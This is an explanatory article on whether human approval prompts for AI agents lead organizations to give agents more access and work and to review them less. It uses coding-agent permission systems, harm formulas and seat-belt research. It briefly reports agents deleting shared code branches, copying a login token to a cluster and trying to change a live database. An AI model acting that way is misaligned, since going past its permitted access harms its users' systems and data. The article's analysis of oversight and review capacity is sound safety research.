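# Whether human approval safeguards lead organizations to deploy AI agents more widely and with more risk

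## Approval steps for AI agents and the idea of risk compensation

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only producing text. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists incidents from an internal log in which one agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. To prevent such mistakes, many developers add an approval safeguard, or approval step, which requires a person to accept or refuse an agent's proposed action, plan or output before it takes effect.

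An approval step is meant to make AI agents safer, but it may also change the behaviour of the people who rely on it. An organization that expects a person to check every risky action may give its agents access to more systems, assign them more work, and monitor them less carefully. The safeguard would then prevent less harm than its designers expected, and in the worst case it would add to the harm. Injury researchers call this risk compensation, and they disagree about how large the effect usually is. Whether it occurs when organizations deploy AI agents is a newer question.

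### One request, from proposal to answer

Coding agents are the best example of the mechanism because their makers document it in detail. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a website. The agent reads the code, changes a file with the developer's permission, and then proposes to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. In the setting Anthropic calls Manual mode, the program around the model holds the command and shows the developer an approval prompt.

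Anthropic's documentation reproduces this prompt, which contains the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves a rule for the future. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands most later decisions to a second AI model. "No" refuses the command, and the agent stops unless the developer adds a reason, in which case it takes the reason into account and continues.

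The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule to a settings file, where it applies to later sessions in the same project. In this example, the rule covers every command that begins with `npm test`. Developers can write much broader rules by hand, including a single line that permits every command of the version-control program git. The prompt therefore lets the user check one action and also expand the agent's access, meaning the systems, data and powers it may use, including what it may do without asking. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and concluded that "always allow" clicks steadily widen an agent's permissions, with no systematic way of narrowing them again. A Claude Code user can delete a saved rule, but has to think to do it.

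Even in Manual mode, Claude Code does not ask for approval before running most commands that only read or list files. It does ask before running commands too complicated for it to analyse. Someone has therefore decided in advance which actions a person should review.

### Other forms of approval

Designers choose how often an agent consults its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles a user can have, from operator, who directs the work throughout, to observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. In the fourth role, approver, the user lets the agent plan and work by itself but steps in when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. The same agent could work with a user in any of the five roles without any change in its abilities.

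Users can approve an agent's plan instead of each command. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent studies the code and writes out what it intends to do, and it normally cannot edit anything until the user accepts the plan. The user then chooses whether to approve each edit or let the agent proceed in auto mode, so one decision can replace dozens. It may also be a better decision, since users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

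Some teams review only an agent's finished work. Programmers have long reviewed one another's work this way through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reads before they join the shared code. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents run overnight and leave finished pull requests for the morning. This kind of review protects the shared code, but it comes too late to prevent harm the agent did while working, such as leaking a password or deleting data outside the project.

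Standing rules determine in advance which actions an agent can take and which need approval. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, require approval for it or forbid it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides the others. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar arrangement for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can contact approved internet addresses, cannot contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Such arrangements are about as common as approval prompts. Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, 14 let users write policies, and 16 let them limit the agent to certain folders, networks or services.

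The last common form is automated review, in which a second AI model replaces the human approver. Claude Code's auto mode passes riskier actions to a classifier model, which permits or blocks them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions using it stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

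Automated review is replacing the human prompt, though it is not an approval safeguard as defined above because no person decides. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in August 2026, and recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Data on Claude Code from late 2026 therefore cover both human and automated checking, and a change in how much access people give the agent may be a response to either.

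### Risk compensation and its three predictions

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers, James Hedlund described the theory as saying that people "use up" the safety that a device or a law has given them. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh point out in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* that some parents take less care with a medicine bottle that has a childproof cap. The cap still works, but a child may now find the bottle on a table instead of a high shelf.

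Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, define risk compensation more strictly, as a case in which two behaviours have opposite effects on the chance of an unwanted event and the one that lowers the chance induces the one that raises it. They distinguish this from risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Homeostasis is one proposed explanation of compensation, but compensation can occur without it. They also insist that compensation is a matter of degree. The parent who leaves the bottle on the table may have lost a tenth of the cap's benefit or all of it.

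The idea of risk compensation leads to three predictions when applied to AI agents. Each compares what an organization does when it has an approval step with what it would have done without one.

- More access: the organization lets agents use systems, data and powers that it would otherwise have withheld. A company might connect an agent to its customer database because an employee must approve every change.
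- More volume: agents carry out more actions or tasks in a given period. The company might extend a trial from one team to all of them.
- Less scrutiny: reviewers give each proposed action less attention, which shows in the time they spend, the requests they refuse or the dangerous actions they catch.

Any one of these predictions can be true while the others are false. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that runs all day unsupervised but whose only tool is a calculator, so it has high volume with very little access. The effects can also be the opposite of those predicted. Approval prompts take time, so a company that requires them may use agents less. Caution in one matter also sometimes spreads to others, and a company careful enough to require approval may also be strict about access.

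Scrutiny needs a more careful comparison than access or volume, because without an approval step there are no prompts for anyone to neglect. One reasonable baseline is the attention people would have paid to the agent's work in other ways, such as watching it closely or testing its output, if they had known there was no other safeguard. Another is the attention the safeguard's designers counted on. A reviewer who pays less attention than that can still catch errors that would be missed if there were no reviewer.

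### Other causes of the same changes

The stricter definition is hard to apply mainly because of the word "induces." In an organization with approval steps, access and volume can rise and scrutiny can fall for reasons unrelated to feeling protected.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. Tired and overconfident reviewers may both click "yes", but the tired reviewer doesn't feel any safer. Fatigue should also get worse as prompts accumulate, whereas misplaced confidence could affect even the first response. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even against one's own knowledge, also lowers scrutiny, and it can occur without tiredness or a safeguard.

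Irritation with approval prompts can also lead users to give agents more access. Trębacz and colleagues observed that some users, frustrated by frequent requests, switch Codex to a mode without enforced limits or write rules so broad that they cover every command beginning with the word `python`. The approval step leads to more access in these cases, but through annoyance rather than overconfidence. The difference may not matter when adding up the damage, but it matters for prevention, because asking fewer and better questions would relieve the annoyance and might do nothing for overconfidence.

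People also trust agents more as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it. However, Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and gradually learned to turn them off.

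Better models give people a sound reason to check less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If reviewers intervene less because there is less to correct, that is not risk compensation. But better models are probably not the only cause. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, whereas one would expect jumps at each new release if the models alone were responsible. This pattern does not show whether the other cause is risk compensation or something else, such as growing trust.

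Finally, pressure to cut costs or raise output might lead an organization to expand its agents' access whether or not it felt protected. Stopping for approval takes time, and Trębacz and colleagues say that a team of agents cannot halt every few minutes to wait for permission. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who do not, although this may be because keener users are the ones who adopt it. Gains of this size would also give an organization a motive to remove approval steps altogether, and widening access after removing a safeguard is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

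These causes can operate together, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate them. If a company introduced approval prompts in January and had doubled its agents' access by December, any of these causes could explain the increase. In the meantime, the company will have bought better models, its staff will have grown used to the agents, and its managers will have seen the problems the delays caused.

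### The user and the organization

The user answers the agent's approval prompts, but the organization's managers and its security and IT staff decide which agents to deploy, what to connect them to and which settings employees may change.

The products reflect this division. Codex users at OpenAI can approve an action once or for the whole session, but only within requirements that administrators set and users cannot override. Claude Code administrators can forbid auto mode or make it the default, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

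Evidence about users therefore need not hold for organizations. A finding that developers approve commands without reading them shows how closely they check the agent, but not whether their employer connected it to the payroll system because it was relying on those approvals. The employer might have done so because a written policy says a person checks every action, without knowing how its staff answer prompts. Or it might know that the checking is poor and limit the agent's access for that reason.

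In most everyday cases of risk compensation, the person who feels protected also decides how much risk to take. A driver who wears a seat belt, for example, also chooses how fast to go. In a large company, the manager who feels reassured by an approval step, the developer who does the reviewing and the customer who suffers from a mistake can be three different people, and the manager may learn little about the quality of the review until something goes wrong. A programmer working alone is both the person reassured and the reviewer, so findings about such users apply less reliably to larger organizations.

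## How wider use can cancel a safeguard's benefit

An approval step can stop most of an agent's harmful actions and still leave a company no safer if the company responds by using agents much more. The larger the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, the more use would have to grow to cancel the benefit.

### The harm formula

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a month, 1% of those actions are harmful, and a harmful action costs $500 on average. If nobody checks, the company should expect ten harmful actions and $5,000 of harm a month. If it adds an approval step and reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions, two get through and the expected harm falls to $1,000. In general:

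Expected harm = N × p × L × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of actions, p is the chance that a given action is harmful, L is the average loss from a harmful action, and c is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the safeguard stops. N × p × L is the company's exposure, the harm its agents would cause if no harmful actions were stopped.

More volume raises N. More access mainly raises L, because a mistake in a customer database does more harm than one in a test folder. It can also raise p if the agent takes on less familiar work. Less scrutiny lowers c.

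If a safeguard has a catch rate of c and exposure grows by a factor of g, harm is g × (1 − c) times what it would have been without the safeguard. The benefit disappears when g reaches 1/(1 − c). With a catch rate of 80%, exposure has to grow fivefold to reach that point. With 50% it has to double, and with 20% it has to grow by a quarter.

The effects of changes in volume, access and scrutiny multiply, so modest changes in all three can raise expected harm as much as a large change in one. If the company runs 50% more actions, the average loss rises by 50%, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, expected harm is $4,500 a month, close to the $5,000 the company started with.

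A catch rate based on the number of actions can also mislead. Suppose that eight of the ten harmful actions cost $100 each and the other two cost $2,100 each. Reviewers who stop only the eight $100 actions have a catch rate of 80%, but they prevent just $800 of the $5,000 in harm. Weighted by loss, the catch rate is 16%, and a 19% increase in exposure would cancel the benefit.

### Measuring the offset

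The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that changed behaviour takes away:

Offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ expected reduction in harm)

The expected reduction is what the safeguard would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour, which is $4,000 a month in the example. If the catch rate stays at 80%, the outcome depends on how far the company expands:

- Partial offset: the company doubles its volume to 2,000 actions. Harm is $2,000, so the actual reduction is $3,000 and the offset is 25%.
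- Full offset: the company runs 5,000 actions. Harm is back at $5,000 and the offset is 100%.
- Backfire: the company runs 7,000 actions. Harm is $7,000, which is $2,000 more than without the safeguard, and the offset is 150%.

The offset can also be negative. If slow approval prompts lead the company to cut back to 800 actions, harm falls to $800 and the safeguard reduces harm slightly more than expected.

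Traffic researchers have a similar measure. Leonard Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of his book on driving, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers expect, where f is the response of road users. The offset is −f. Evans objected to calling this quantity "risk compensation" because the name assumes an explanation before anyone has established one. The same caution applies to agents, since fatigue or irritation with the prompts could also produce an offset.

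### When reviewers run out of time

So far the catch rate has been held constant, whether reviewers check 1,000 actions or 7,000. Suppose instead that a team can properly review 120 actions a day and stops 80% of them, but approves any beyond that without checking. For simplicity, assume every action is harmful and causes one unit of harm if it runs. Without an approval step, the team would run 60 actions a day.

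| Actions per day | Approval step | Actions stopped | Units of harm | Overall catch rate | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 0 | 60 | n/a | n/a |
| 60 | Yes | 48 | 12 | 80% | 0% |
| 120 | Yes | 96 | 24 | 80% | 25% |
| 156 | Yes | 96 | 60 | 62% | 100% |
| 240 | Yes | 96 | 144 | 40% | 275% |

The result reverses because the reviewers can stop at most 96 actions a day, while the number of actions can keep growing. Each additional action adds a fifth of a unit of harm up to 120 actions a day, and a full unit after that. At 156 actions a day, the team is running 96 more than it would have run without approval, and the extra harm equals the harm the reviewers prevent. If the catch rate had stayed at 80%, the team could have gone to 300 actions a day before losing the benefit.

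Even a careful manager could make this mistake. If she measures the catch rate at 120 actions and assumes it will hold at 240, she expects 48 units of harm, less than the original 60, but the actual harm is 144. Few of a real agent's actions are harmful, so it might take months of losses before she notices the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing human review, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

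Overload may also worsen reviews that the team would otherwise have done well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. An automatic guard scored 125 possible agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, and either let each one run or sent it to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer handled fewer harmless requests. Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve with practice before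 they tire. If reviewers behave this way, a small rise in volume could increase the catch rate.

Reviewers with more work may check less even when they aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how closely to examine it. Every minute she spends on one draft delays the rest of the queue, so the busier she is, the more suspicious a draft must look before she examines it. She checks more readily when a missed error would have serious consequences.

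The reversal also depends on what happens to the actions that nobody has time to review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that human reviewers are always accurate, so sending them too much work causes only delay. If the team in the example held its surplus actions until someone could read them properly, it would never run more than 120 a day and harm would stay at 24 units. However, an approval step only makes the agent wait for an answer, and a reviewer can answer without reading the request.

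### Two theories of how people respond

The arithmetic shows how much use would have to grow to cancel a safeguard's benefit, but not whether an organization will expand its use that much. Two theories, both developed largely to explain road accidents, make different predictions about this.

The economist Sam Peltzman treated safety as something people trade for other things they want. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that engineers were probably overestimating how many lives car safety devices would save, because drivers would change how they drove. A safer car lets a driver go faster at the same risk, and some drivers will give up part of the added safety for speed.

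The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* models this with a few numbers. "Driving intensity" covers speed, overtaking and anything else that saves time or is fun but adds risk. It equals the car's safety level multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction is intensity multiplied by the chance of not having an accident. With a safety level of 1, the driver's best choice is an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 50%. The chapter uses an unrealistically high risk to make its graph readable. If the safety level doubles, the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%, so the change in driving fully offsets the safety improvement. An engineer who expected the same driving would have predicted that the risk would fall to 25%.

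The safer car affects the driver's choice in two ways. Each increase in intensity now adds less risk, which encourages the driver to choose more intensity and accept more risk in the process. But the safer car also makes the driver better off overall, and someone who is better off can have both more intensity and more safety. In this model the two effects on risk cancel exactly, but only because of the formula chosen for satisfaction. If the driver had no use for an intensity above 0.75, the risk would settle at 37.5% and the offset would be 50%. A company that uses agents to process invoices might behave like that driver, since it has a limited number of invoices.

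Peltzman's theory therefore allows an offset of any size. The economist David Henderson explains why in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* with an analogy to prices. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more on it in total. Similarly, an approval step with an 80% catch rate cuts the harm per unit of exposure to a fifth, so total harm falls unless the organization increases its exposure at least fivefold. The increase might be larger than that. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, notes that Peltzman showed deaths could in principle rise. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, used a model of accident losses to work out when regulation backfires, and found that greater aversion to risk makes the offset relatively larger. This may be because cautious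 people have more precautions to relax.

Peltzman's data suggested that drivers had cancelled almost all of the benefit, but other researchers dispute this. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

Evans doubted that drivers weigh saved time against the risk of death. He pointed out that people who stroll to their cars after work are unlikely to start counting seconds once they are driving. But he allowed that an employer who pays a driver by the hour knows exactly what time is worth. Companies deploying agents are closer to that employer because they have budgets and output targets, so the theory may describe them better than it describes the average motorist.

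The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), concluding that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk it is willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the process to a thermostat. A rise in accidents makes people more careful and a fall makes them less careful, which keeps risk near the level they accept. The theory implies that if cigarettes were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many.

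If a company tolerates $5,000 a month in losses from its agents and an approval step cuts them to $1,000, risk homeostasis predicts that the company will expand its use of agents until losses return to $5,000. Harm per action will then have fallen by 80%, but harm per month will be unchanged. The ILO Encyclopaedia makes the same distinction for roads, where accidents per kilometre can fall without any fall in accidents per hour of driving. According to the theory, lasting improvement requires lowering the losses the company will tolerate, for instance by making failures more expensive for it.

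Evans rejected the theory and compared debating it to debating whether the earth is flat, partly because observed responses to safety measures vary widely, while the theory requires people to offset every measure fully. He also argued that people often cannot hold risk constant even if they want to, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising. That objection is serious for AI agents, because a company must know its current risk to hold it constant, and one serious incident every few years gives it very little information. The ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that people who consistently misjudge a risk will end up away from their target. A company that overestimates its reviewers could therefore take on more risk than it intended, and its approval step could increase overall risk even if Wilde was right that the company aims to keep risk constant.

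A reliable finding of a 30% offset would count heavily against Wilde's theory but be compatible with Peltzman's. This makes Peltzman's theory easier to defend but less useful for predicting what any particular company will do.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, extend this kind of reasoning to AI catastrophes. The three philosophers imagine a mountaineer who is bound to lose her grip at some point. Chalk on her hands would keep her going for longer but would not get her to the top, so all it would do is add to the distance she drops. Their argument about AI has four premises:

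- A major failure of AI will happen sooner or later. They have in mind a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more capable AI is at the time of its first such failure, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
- Safety measures delay that failure to a time when AI is more capable.
- People should avoid doing what they expect to make matters worse.

Together, these premises imply that people should not adopt safety measures. The paper presents this conclusion as a puzzle and challenges anyone who rejects it to identify the faulty premise.

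A small example shows how the argument could apply to approval steps. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance each month of causing a serious incident, and each month the company gives it more access, which adds $10,000 to the cost of any incident. On average, the first incident comes in the fifth month and costs $50,000. An approval step that stops 80% of incidents reduces the monthly chance to one in 25, so the first incident comes in the 25th month and costs $250,000 on average.

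The first failure is five times as bad, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict, but also five times as rare. If the company withdraws the extra access after each incident and starts again, it loses an average of $10,000 a month with or without the approval step, which is a full offset. The result is a backfire if the potential loss grows by a larger amount each month, and a partial offset if the company stops extending access after a year. A worse first failure therefore does not always mean more total harm. The second premise is most plausible for disasters so large that nobody can start again, which is the kind Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

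One reply they consider is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than AI's power to do damage. They answer that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, and that protecting things takes precision that wrecking them doesn't. Even if safety kept up on average, it would sometimes fall behind. Human approvers are a good example of this dependence on fallible people.

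Other critics object to the focus on the first failure. They argue that a bad failure might teach people more than a mild one, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their reasoning applies equally to the second and third failures, and that nobody can be confident about such large future benefits. Critics also argue that if disaster is coming regardless, preventing smaller accidents in the meantime would still save lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the answer here depends on the details, but add that a good safety record could attract investment, speed up AI development and bring the disaster closer.

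Another reply is to accept that failures will happen and limit the damage. The authors think this faces the same obstacles, because repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and because measures meant to limit damage often delay failures too. They make an exception for handholds fixed to the rock, which would help the mountaineer climb and give her something to grab as she fell. Backups and limits on an agent's access are similar, since they reduce the loss even when a reviewer misses something. An approval prompt is more like the chalk, because it does nothing to contain a harmful command once someone has approved it.

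Cappelen and colleagues exempt precautions such as door locks and the sterilization of surgical tools from the argument, because locking a door does not produce more dangerous burglars. The argument applies to approval steps only if they lead organizations to give agents more access or work, and whether they do has to be settled by evidence. Even if they do, the argument is weaker for everyday agent errors than for catastrophes, because a company can survive and learn from a failure such as a deleted branch of code.

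### Choosing the baseline

The offset formula compares an agent that needs approval with the same agent running without it. Other comparisons can give a different verdict on the same facts. Take the team that runs 120 actions with approval and suffers 24 units of harm:

- If it would otherwise have run 60 actions without approval, the approval step prevents 36 units.
- If it would otherwise have used no agent, the agent adds 24 units, minus whatever harm the staff would have caused by doing the work themselves.
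- If it would otherwise have run 60 actions with an automated check that stopped 70% of them, harm would have been 18 units and the approval step makes things 6 units worse.

The right baseline is what the organization would have done without the safeguard, which outsiders rarely know. If a company would never have deployed an agent without human approval, the approval step had no agent harm to reduce. The expected reduction is then zero, and the offset formula is undefined because it divides by that reduction.

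Researchers can avoid this by adding up the harm across many organizations. Suppose ten companies each run 120 actions with approval, causing 240 units of harm in total. Without approval, six of them would have run 60 actions each and the other four would have had no agents, causing 360 units in total. Approval was expected to prevent 288 units at those six companies, but total harm fell by only 120, so the offset is 58%. Studying the six companies alone would give an offset of 25%, which is much too low because it leaves out the four companies that use agents only because of the approval step.

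### More harm and more benefit

An approval step can backfire and still be worthwhile, because the additional work has value too. Henderson points out that getting somewhere faster by car is a benefit, which a count of deaths leaves out. Suppose each action in the team example produces 1.5 units of value, even if the reviewers stop it, perhaps because the agent then finds a safe alternative. Without approval, 60 actions yield 90 units of value and 60 of harm, a net gain of 30. With approval, 240 actions yield 360 units of value and 144 of harm. Harm more than doubles, but the net gain rises to 216, before subtracting the reviewers' time. Cappelen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but say the benefits of mass air travel are much greater.

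The calculation changes when the company gets all of the benefit but bears only part of the harm. Suppose each action is worth only 0.8 units to the company, and customers bear half of the harm. Beyond 120 actions, each additional action causes one unit of harm, so it does more harm than good overall. But the company gains 0.8 units and bears only 0.5, so it has a reason to keep adding actions.

*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) presents a model in which people respond to any safeguard by taking more risk, but the effect on outsiders depends on the kind of safeguard. In the model, rules that reduce people's own loss from each accident increase the harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. Insurance against agent errors would be the first kind. An approval step should reduce the number of accidents, and so protect outsiders too, provided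 that reviewers look for harm to customers as carefully as for harm to their employer.

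## What studies of drivers, patients and industries found

Peltzman's theory doesn't specify how much of a safeguard's benefit people lose by behaving differently, so researchers have to measure this offset. They have tried since the 1970s, mostly for car safety rules, and their estimates range from no offset to a full one. Anyone who studies approval steps will face the same problems that produced this range.

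### The dispute over US car safety rules

In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman estimated the number of people who would have died without these rules. Using US accident data for 1947 to 1972, he estimated how the death rate before regulation had varied with income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and the passage of time. He then projected the death rate forward as if the rules did not exist, and compared the projection with the actual death rate.

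Peltzman's most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." According to Econlib, deaths of vehicle occupants fell, but deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists rose. Peltzman also found more crashes that damaged only property, as one would expect if people drove less carefully in safer cars.

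This method depends on the projection of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose 50,000 people die on the roads in a year. If the equation predicts 50,000 deaths without the rules, the estimate of lives saved is zero, and if it predicts 55,000, the estimate is 5,000. A 10% error in the forecast would therefore decide whether the rules appear to have saved anyone. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which was published with a reply from Peltzman, criticizes this step. It reports that his equations were unstable when rebuilt, that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that some of the variables he included were correlated with one another. His comparisons across places and over time also gave different results for the influence of important factors.

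Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Robertson pointed to studies in which seat belts and federal vehicle standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Peltzman agreed that the devices protect people in a crash but argued that there were more crashes, so these studies alone do not refute him. Robertson also argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths, and that the facts did not support Peltzman's picture of drivers who take risks to gain time for earning money.

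Economists then repeated Peltzman's analysis with better data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the period to 1981 and estimated deaths of car occupants separately from deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. They also accounted for factors Peltzman had omitted, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads, on motorways and by trucks. They found signs that pedestrians and cyclists had become less safe, but the effect was far too small to offset the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

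Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, used ideas from psychology about how people perceive risk, and concluded that drivers offset enough of the safety gain to matter. They expected new seat-belt mandates, combined with higher speed limits, to reduce total deaths only modestly. But their estimates of the offset were imprecise and depended heavily on the mathematical form of the equation. For example, a researcher has to assume that a rule removes either a fixed number of deaths or a fixed percentage of them, and the data may not show which is right.

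Peltzman later called his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work." He told Chicago Booth Review that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper today, he would ask her to redo it. He still thinks the question was good and that some offsetting follows any regulation, even if its size is disputed. Few later studies of the same rules support an offset close to 100%.

### Whose deaths count

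Studies disagree partly because they count different victims. A seat belt protects its wearer but not a cyclist the car hits, so if belts make drivers careless, the clearest sign should be more deaths outside the car. Vrolix reports two studies of seat-belt laws that separated people inside the car from those outside it. Harvey and Durbin examined monthly British casualties from 1969 to 1984, before and after the law of January 1983. William Evans (not the Leonard Evans who rejected risk homeostasis) and John Graham compared the 50 US states from 1975 to 1987.

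| Seat-belt law | In the car | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% fewer driver casualties | 7.8% more deaths | 13.4% more deaths |
| US states | about 8% fewer occupant deaths | 8.7% more deaths | 14.3% more deaths |

The US increases are for states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because far more people die inside cars than on bicycles. In an imaginary state with 800 deaths a year among car occupants and 200 among pedestrians, an 8% fall in the first group would save 64 people and an 8.7% rise in the second would kill 17, offsetting about 27% of the saving. The true offset could be higher, because any extra risk that drivers took with their own lives has already reduced the 8%.

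The increases may also have other causes, as Harvey and Durbin cautioned about theirs. In another British comparison, the geographer John Adams found that vehicles covered by the belt law accounted for a growing share of fatal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Part of that increase disappeared when Shannon and Szatmari later accounted for how far each type of vehicle travelled. In the United States, Calkins and Zlatoper linked belt laws to more deaths overall in 1988, which would mean the laws backfired. But they compared states in only two separate years, so they could not easily tell whether a law had caused deaths or a state had passed it because deaths were already high. An analysis of federal records for 1985 to 2002 linked higher belt use to fewer pedestrian deaths.

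Comparing a law's effect on all road deaths with its effect on occupant deaths can mislead. Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, studied New Zealand's belt law in 1991 and found that belt use had about half as much effect on all road deaths as on occupant deaths. Vrolix lists this as evidence of offsetting. But if the effects are measured in percentages and half of the people killed are outside cars, a 20% fall in occupant deaths lowers total deaths by 10% even when nobody drives differently. The result would point to offsetting only if the ratio of the two effects were smaller than the occupants' share of deaths.

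Researchers studying approval steps could make the same mistake by counting only the harm that reviewers are looking for. If reviewers watch for deleted files, for instance, researchers should also count the times an agent sends customers' data to the wrong place.

### Crash tests, crash reports and whole populations

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, attribute the confusion about seat belts to the data researchers use. Crash tests measure how a belt affects a body at a given speed, but not whether wearing one changes how people drive. Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed. If a belt halves the chance of dying once a crash happens, but wearers crash 20% more often, their overall risk of death falls by only 40%. Comparing only people who crashed would miss that difference. Careful drivers are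 also more likely to wear belts and less likely to crash badly, which can make belts look more effective than they are.

Maheshri and Winston prefer data on whole populations, such as deaths per mile in states that adopted seat belt laws in different years. These data include the many drivers who never crashed, and the staggered dates help separate the laws' effects from national trends. But they show little about which drivers changed their behaviour or why. In the studies they compare, crash tests and crash reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while population studies suggest about 10%. Maheshri and Winston see the gap as a sign of how much crash tests and crash reports overstate the benefit by ignoring drivers' behaviour.

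Some of the gap would probably exist even if belts had no effect on how people drive. A crash test compares a belted person with an unbelted one, but a belt law affects only people who were not already wearing belts. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and a law raises their use from 50% to 70%, occupant deaths should fall by about 12% with no change in driving. The people who resist belts longest may also be the worst drivers, so those who started wearing them first may have had the least to gain. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different quantities in different settings, but do not think the settings can explain so large a difference. Yet one of the population studies they rely on, by Cohen and Einav (2003), found no evidence that greater belt use had changed how people drove.

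As a further check, the economists Maheshri and Winston note that seat belt use in the United States rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut risk by 45%, that increase would be expected to reduce occupant deaths by about 14%. However, Americans drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by more than total deaths, and mobile phones have given drivers a new distraction. Maheshri and Winston concede that their comparison does not control for other influences.

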